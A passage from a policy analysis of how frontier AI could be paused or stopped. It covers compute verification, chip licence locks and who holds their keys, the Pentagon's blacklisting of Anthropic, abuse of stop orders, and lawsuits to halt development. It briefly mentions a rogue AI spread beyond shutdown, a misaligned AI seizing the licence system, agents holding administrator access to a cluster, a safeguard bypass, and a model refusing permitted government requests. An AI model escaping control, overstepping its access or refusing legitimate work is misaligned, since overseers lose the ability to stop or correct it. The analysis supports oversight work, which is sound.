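| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. That figure depends on a single study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a country could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and there may be enough untraced chips to fill one. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest could probably be traced too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate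 that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

A cheat could also split a cluster into many small ones. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. It's unclear whether this method can produce models that match the best ones. If it can, a cheat could train them in a hundred containers instead of one conspicuous building.

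In the earlier example of two rival countries, inspectors needed only an even chance of catching a cheat. Their chance of finding a site with 100,000 chips is probably higher than that, partly because hundreds of people would have to build, supply and run it, and any of them might talk. Their chance of finding a site with 1,000 chips is probably less than even. Inspectors enforcing a treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to worry about sites that small, while those enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ mostly would not.

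Inspectors would also have to check any limits on research, such as the draft treaty's ban on making training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and no method can rule out that someone, somewhere, is running a saved copy. If a rogue system had already spread to ordinary computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. The last resorts they list for further study include cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

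### The life of a chip licence

Inspectors would have much less to do if chips stopped working without permission. The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip, and each block controls something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. A licence would work as follows:

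1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and refuses to work.
2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends the numbers to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer decides whether to approve the chip. If so, it signs each number with a private key, and the signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into its wiring. It also checks that the number is the one it just generated, so an old or copied licence fails.
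5. If both are correct, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and starts working. Each operation uses up one unit.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Petrie chose expiry over an "off" signal because an owner could block the signal by disconnecting the chip. Ansari describes a less strict scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which an expired chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. That may not be strict enough for a large cluster, because 100,000 expired chips would still do the work of 1,000 normal ones, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in a month.

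In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance limits how much work it can do, not when it can do it, so the stop isn't immediate. A chip with a day's allowance left can run for another day, and an idle chip can save its allowance for later. An inspector could erase the saved allowance by turning the chip off and on. An issuer could also grant smaller allowances, but then a broken internet connection would soon halt innocent users. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. These would stop chips too slowly in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, so chip licences seem better suited to enforcing a long pause.

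To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to include protection against attacks such as sudden changes in voltage. Nobody has manufactured the design, so neither estimate has been tested on a real chip. Ansari thinks that even a good lock could not keep a national laboratory from breaking into a few chips. A more realistic aim is to make breaking into thousands of them impractical and to ensure that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find.

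If the locks worked, an issuer who withheld licence renewals could be fairly confident, without visiting the chips, that they had stopped. A country should therefore test the locks before it has to rely on them. Inspectors could let the licences of some randomly chosen chips expire and check whether those chips stop. If 5% of the chips had faulty or disabled locks, a test of 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Petrie also proposes taking a sample of chips apart and photographing their circuits to look for a hidden way around the lock. By comparison, the Kill Switch Act's audit would come only after an order to stop.

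None of this would help with the millions of chips already sold, because nobody can add new circuits to a finished chip. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses security features some chips already have, which could be ready sooner, but one successful physical attack might defeat it. The other option is to move older chips into buildings with inspectors and external sensors.

Older chips will also provide a smaller share of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, today's chips would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. But they could still train models as capable as today's, and probably better ones as algorithms improve.

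### Who holds the key

Suppose a bank in São Paulo buys chips with these locks. The bank owns the chips, but whoever holds the private key decides every few days whether they keep working.

If Nvidia holds the key, the bank depends on both its supplier and the US government, since the Commerce Department could order Nvidia to withhold renewals, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off users in June. Giving the key directly to the government would therefore change less than it seems to, although it would remove a company that might object or go to court.

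Brazil would have more protection if the chips accepted a licence signed by any one of several governments, but then one government friendly to a dangerous project could keep it running. If the United States, China and Brazil all had to sign, any of them could stop the chips by refusing. A majority rule would fall between the two. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, the lowest grade on a four-point scale. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to store the keys or what should happen when one government doesn't answer.

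The choice is also hard to change later. Because the public key is part of the chip's wiring, a treaty signed in 2030 could not replace the keys in chips made in 2029. The old holder could hand over the private key, but nobody could be sure it hadn't kept a copy.

A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the key were lost, the chips would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries or regions, using different keys for different batches of chips, and splitting each key so that several parties must cooperate to use it. Extra backups protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal the key from, which makes splitting it especially important. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could break into the system and shut off other AIs.

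### Why Nvidia and China distrust built-in switches

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to track the location of advanced AI chips or monitor inventories of them. Its text says that it must not be read as requiring a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes Nvidia's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the bill cleared the last committee obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

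In March the chip industry called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia staff answering, "yeah, of course we can do this." On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A company's claim that a safety measure is impossible therefore deserves some scepticism, though a location check is much simpler than a lock that must survive physical attack.

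The security objection to built-in switches is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Officials repeatedly called it secure, until a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in 1994. Unlike the Clipper chip, Petrie's blocks store no secret for a thief to extract and would not give anyone access to the owner's data. But Petrie accepts that a flaw could stop legitimate users' chips, and a lock on millions of chips would be an attractive target in a war.

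China has similar fears about much milder measures. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. A chip that stops working without an American signature would confirm the regulator's suspicions. Letting Chinese engineers inspect the design would help, but not enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for sabotage, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

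The most promising approach is to keep the verification equipment outside the chip. Each country could attach its own electrical current probes to the other's machines, but the probes could not shut them down. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, a passive splitter divides the light in an optical cable so that the operator can check that only fingerprints reach the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. China and the United States could then verify each other's stops without either handing over an off switch. Each country could still turn its machines back on, though the other would probably notice.

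### What could be ready, and when

Two willing governments could already verify a complete shutdown of known data centres by using on-site inspectors and power meters. They could also hold surprise drills at those sites to test the brake. Avellar and Grunewald think location checks, better inspections and random return requests could be in use within about a year. An electrical current probe can tell training from permitted work, but only in a laboratory test on one chip, and the traffic recorder is still a design.

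Chip licences are much further away. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If work began in earnest today, the chips would be in widespread use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. A licence requirement is enforceable because chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries. Ansari expects that concentration to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, the licences could arrive too late to be made compulsory everywhere.

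Governments have good reason to pay for prototypes soon, but a pause that began in 2027 would have to rely instead on turning machines off and letting the other side's inspectors watch, which is crude and expensive. A partial halt that kept hospitals and businesses supplied with existing models would be easier to tolerate, but for now it would require much more trust.

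## How a stop could be abused, and how it could be contested

Inspectors can confirm that a model has stopped without knowing whether anyone had a good reason to stop it. Three kinds of abuse have some precedent. A government could use a brake to punish a company or silence a service it dislikes, a company could use one against a customer or rival, and an intruder could seize the controls.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

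The clearest American example began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

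On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the disputed restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to. These threats were inconsistent, because a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

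Congress wrote the supply chain law to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military computer systems. Before using it, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement, and the record does not show which milder measures it considered. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

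On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond, and had misused the law.

But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required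 malicious intent.

So the wider bans fell, while the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to put contractors who rely on Claude at risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) judged that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

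The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Steptoe notes that the appeals court didn't dispute Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but read the second law as not requiring bad motives. That is worrying for anyone drafting a stop law, because a power that requires only a reasonable security concern is easy to use against a critic. In October, seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties similarly told the court that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

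The designation did not switch Claude off for the public. If Hegseth had also been able to do that, he could have made a much stronger threat on February 24.

### What internet shutdowns suggest

A government might also want to silence a service because of what it tells people, such as a chatbot that answers questions about police violence during a protest. Governments already do this to the internet as a whole, usually citing public safety. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during conflicts and protests.

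India is a useful test of safeguards because it is a democracy with independent courts and rules on internet shutdowns. In August 2019 the government cut off the internet in Kashmir, and it did not fully restore fast mobile service for 18 months. In January 2020 India's Supreme Court held that officials must publish shutdown orders, keep them proportionate and review them regularly, and that they may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Yet Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024, second only to Myanmar. The rules may have made some shutdowns shorter or easier to challenge, but they didn't make them rare.

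An AI stop could be less visible than an internet shutdown, which everyone in a city notices. A government could ask a company to disable one feature for one group of users.

### A supplier that walks away

The Pentagon warned in its memo that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" its model during a military operation. Any state that depends on a foreign or uncooperative supplier has reason to worry about this.

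The evidence about Claude Gov, the version made for national security users, went against the Pentagon. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which runs on systems the company can't reach. The company submitted evidence that it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what officials type into it, and the government did not rebut this. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

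The Pentagon had somewhat better evidence for a milder worry. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A Pentagon official also testified that Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would have reason to object. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

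This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a poor one for making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude for its payroll. Everyone in the case agreed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

The fear is much better founded for models that run on the developer's own servers. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* objects that the June order cut off Britain without warning, and says that over-reliance on foreign technology is becoming "inherently risky". In that case the supplier wanted to keep serving its customers and its government wouldn't allow it, but a British hospital would have lost access to the model whichever of them made the decision.

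A state can protect itself from a supplier's stop by running its own copy of a model, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, or by using an open-weight model. But the supplier then can't stop the model if it begins to behave dangerously. Anthropic, for example, can't reach the Pentagon's copy. A government that insists on independence from its supplier therefore needs a working stop of its own.

Companies have also cut off access to their models for competitive reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

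That is a harsh but ordinary commercial decision, and nobody presented it as a safety measure. But a company with a legal duty to suspend risky users could call the next such decision a safety measure. A simple rule would reduce the temptation. A developer that cuts off a customer for safety reasons would have to report the reasons to a regulator within a day or so, and one that does it for business reasons would have to give the notice its contract promises.

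### An intruder at the switch

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. As AI agents move into banking, power grids and water systems, whoever seized the switch could stop all of those agents at once. The essay concedes that its main example, the Clipper encryption chip, exposed people's messages, whereas a kill switch could only interrupt a service.

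In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the computers that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The intruders planted software that could have let them reprogram the controllers, but something went wrong and the controllers shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. An attacker who controls a brake can do harm by stopping a plant that is running safely or by preventing a stop when it is running dangerously. The second is probably worse, and it would be worse for AI too.

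The main reply to the worry that a required shutdown switch could be stolen is that developers already have such controls. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, although no law had required it to build a switch, so a thief who wanted to turn off an American model could already target the developer's controls. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that under the AI Kill Switch Act the developer would keep the switch and officials would not have one of their own.

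Developers can also check that an order is genuine if officials sign it with a private key. Signing wouldn't protect against an outsider who had stolen the key, or an intruder who already had administrator access to the servers, as OpenAI's own agents did on one research cluster in July.

Some ordinary precautions would help. The developer could keep the stop system separate from the network the models use, require two employees to confirm an order by phone, and make the first stage of any stop easy to reverse, so that a false order would interrupt service for hours without destroying anything.

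With these in place, CyberScoop's objection looks weak against a rule requiring developers to keep and test a switch that most of them already have. It is much stronger against locks inside chips, because those would add a new target.

### What a fair stop order would need

Passwords and signatures do nothing about an official who holds the key legitimately and uses it badly. Only legal safeguards can deal with that.

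The first is a duty to give reasons before acting. The former officials who supported Anthropic said a legitimate security decision involves identifying a specific threat, assessing the consequences, considering alternatives and writing the reasoning down. They complained that in Anthropic's case "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". Written reasons can't prevent bad faith, but they make it easier to prove. Judge Lin relied heavily on discrepancies between what officials wrote in the memo and what they were saying and doing at the same time.

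The developer also needs to see the evidence and respond to it. This is difficult with AI because the evidence may show how to get past a model's safeguards. But a judge could hear it in private, and an outside laboratory could repeat the test. In June, either side could have checked Anthropic's comparison with weaker models within a few days.

Orders should expire quickly unless the government renews them based on current evidence. The FRONTIER Act's initial 45-day period would do this, but it is longer than the June shutdown lasted.

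Review also has to be quick, and the Pentagon case shows how slow courts can be. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement. The court in Washington took 28 days, from March 11 to April 8, to deny Anthropic's emergency motion to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The June order lasted 18 days, so a court working at that speed would have ruled on even an emergency motion only after the models were back.

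American export law makes court review even harder. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Anthropic relied partly on that law to win in California. To challenge the June order, it would have had to argue mainly that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is considerably harder than showing that a decision was arbitrary.

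An order should also state what the developer must do to have its model restored. Perez points out that officials restored the June models in stages and on the basis of evidence, a "structured reopening" that is almost entirely missing from current laws on stopping AI. The process Commerce improvised was sensible, but if the first letter had included the conditions, Anthropic could have started meeting them that night.

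Liability is the hardest of these to get right. If nobody pays for a wrongful stop, officials can be careless with other people's businesses, but if they or their agencies have to pay for every mistake, they will hesitate, which is already the more common failure. A sensible compromise would be for the government to compensate a company and its customers only when officials had no reasonable basis for the stop or acted for an improper purpose. A developer that hid evidence of danger should get no compensation.

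### Whether to build the power first or define it first

Perez thinks governments should now build the legal means of stopping AI, in two layers. The first would make sure that someone can stop a dangerous system. Companies would have to maintain a working stop at each place where an agent can be halted, officials would gain emergency authority over infrastructure such as cloud servers, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. The second layer, for when the stop fails, includes backups that work without AI.

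Klaassen and Frazier are warier, finding it "dangerously unclear" who would control a kill switch and what it would be for. The "if anyone" in their title leaves open whether anyone should have the power. They cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Such pressure could easily lead Congress to create the power before defining it.

Perez wants the law to settle the same points, and also to determine who is responsible for a stop that fails, comes too late or is wrongful. The main difference is how much each side fears having no brake. The events of 2026 support Perez on this, since the June order was issued without a stop law.

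Klaassen and Frazier's questions are most useful against the emergency authority over cloud servers in his plan. It is the least targeted power on his list, and so the easiest to abuse. An official who ordered a cloud company to cut off one developer could take down thousands of unrelated businesses, or threaten to. That power should have the shortest time limit and the strictest review.

Two of Perez's other proposals would also limit abuse, though that isn't his main reason for making them. If regulators and evaluators can see a developer's records, officials have less excuse for acting on a rumour, and a judge has evidence to examine. A hospital that can work for a week without its AI model is less vulnerable to a dangerous system, a wrongful stop order or a supplier's threat to withdraw the model.

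### How June might have gone

Suppose a law had already required a stop order to come with written reasons, restart conditions and a hearing within seven days. The order would lapse unless the government justified it at the hearing.

| Date | What happened | What the law would have added |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce sent its letter and Anthropic withdrew both models | The letter would describe the bypass and say what Anthropic had to fix |
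| June 13 to 18 | Company staff and officials met almost daily | Both sides would give a judge their evidence, including Anthropic's tests of other models |
| June 19 | Both models stayed offline | Commerce would have to justify each model's suspension separately |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 returned for approved organisations | They might have had it back a week earlier |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted the remaining controls | Commerce would have to lift them once Anthropic met the stated conditions |

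The models would probably still have gone offline on June 12. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and no court could have weighed the evidence in that time. A court also should not have to weigh the evidence before a stop takes effect if there is a real chance that a model is helping attackers.

The hearing would have mattered more for Mythos 5, because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Commerce could have argued that foreign intelligence services might gain access through one of those organisations, but it would have needed some evidence.

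For Fable 5 the result is harder to guess. A judge as deferential as the majority in the Pentagon case might have accepted the government's worry and let the order stand until Anthropic finished its new classifier. Review would then have barely changed the length of the shutdown, but it would still have produced a public ruling on what the government must show. Rozenshtein called the actual order "standardless", and without such a ruling the next company to receive an order will know hardly more than Anthropic did about the standard the government has to meet.

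Review should also happen automatically, without anyone having to sue. A customer's lawsuit against the June order ended without a ruling because access was restored first, and a company negotiating with officials every day may not want to sue them.

### Asking a judge to stop the whole field

Courts can also order a stop. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking the Superior Court in San Francisco to halt frontier AI development. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

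The advocacy groups suing the AI companies rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They name five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, roughly a harm to public health or comfort. Much of their argument draws on statements by the companies' own leaders. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

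As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. This California law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible. It will be much harder to persuade a judge that building a more capable model is itself unlawful, because no statute prohibits it.

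Plaintiffs in other cases seek narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. In October eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country, seeking orders against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

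Giving the brake to a judge has advantages. Judges don't sell AI models, they must hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. They can also act when an administration won't. But they have no technical staff and can act only when somebody sues. A judge who granted the nonprofits' request would have to decide which models count as frontier models, find out whether the companies had stopped, and say when they could start again. American judges have appointed outside monitors to do comparable work in prisons and police departments, and some of those cases have lasted decades. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, leaving Moonshot free to continue.

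Scattered lawsuits also work like a brake that any one holder can pull. OpenAI now faces requests for court orders from the nonprofits, Florida and eight other states. If ten judges, deciding independently, each had a 5% chance of wrongly granting a request, the chance of at least one wrongful order would be about 40%. Appeals would correct some of those mistakes, though probably not within 18 days.
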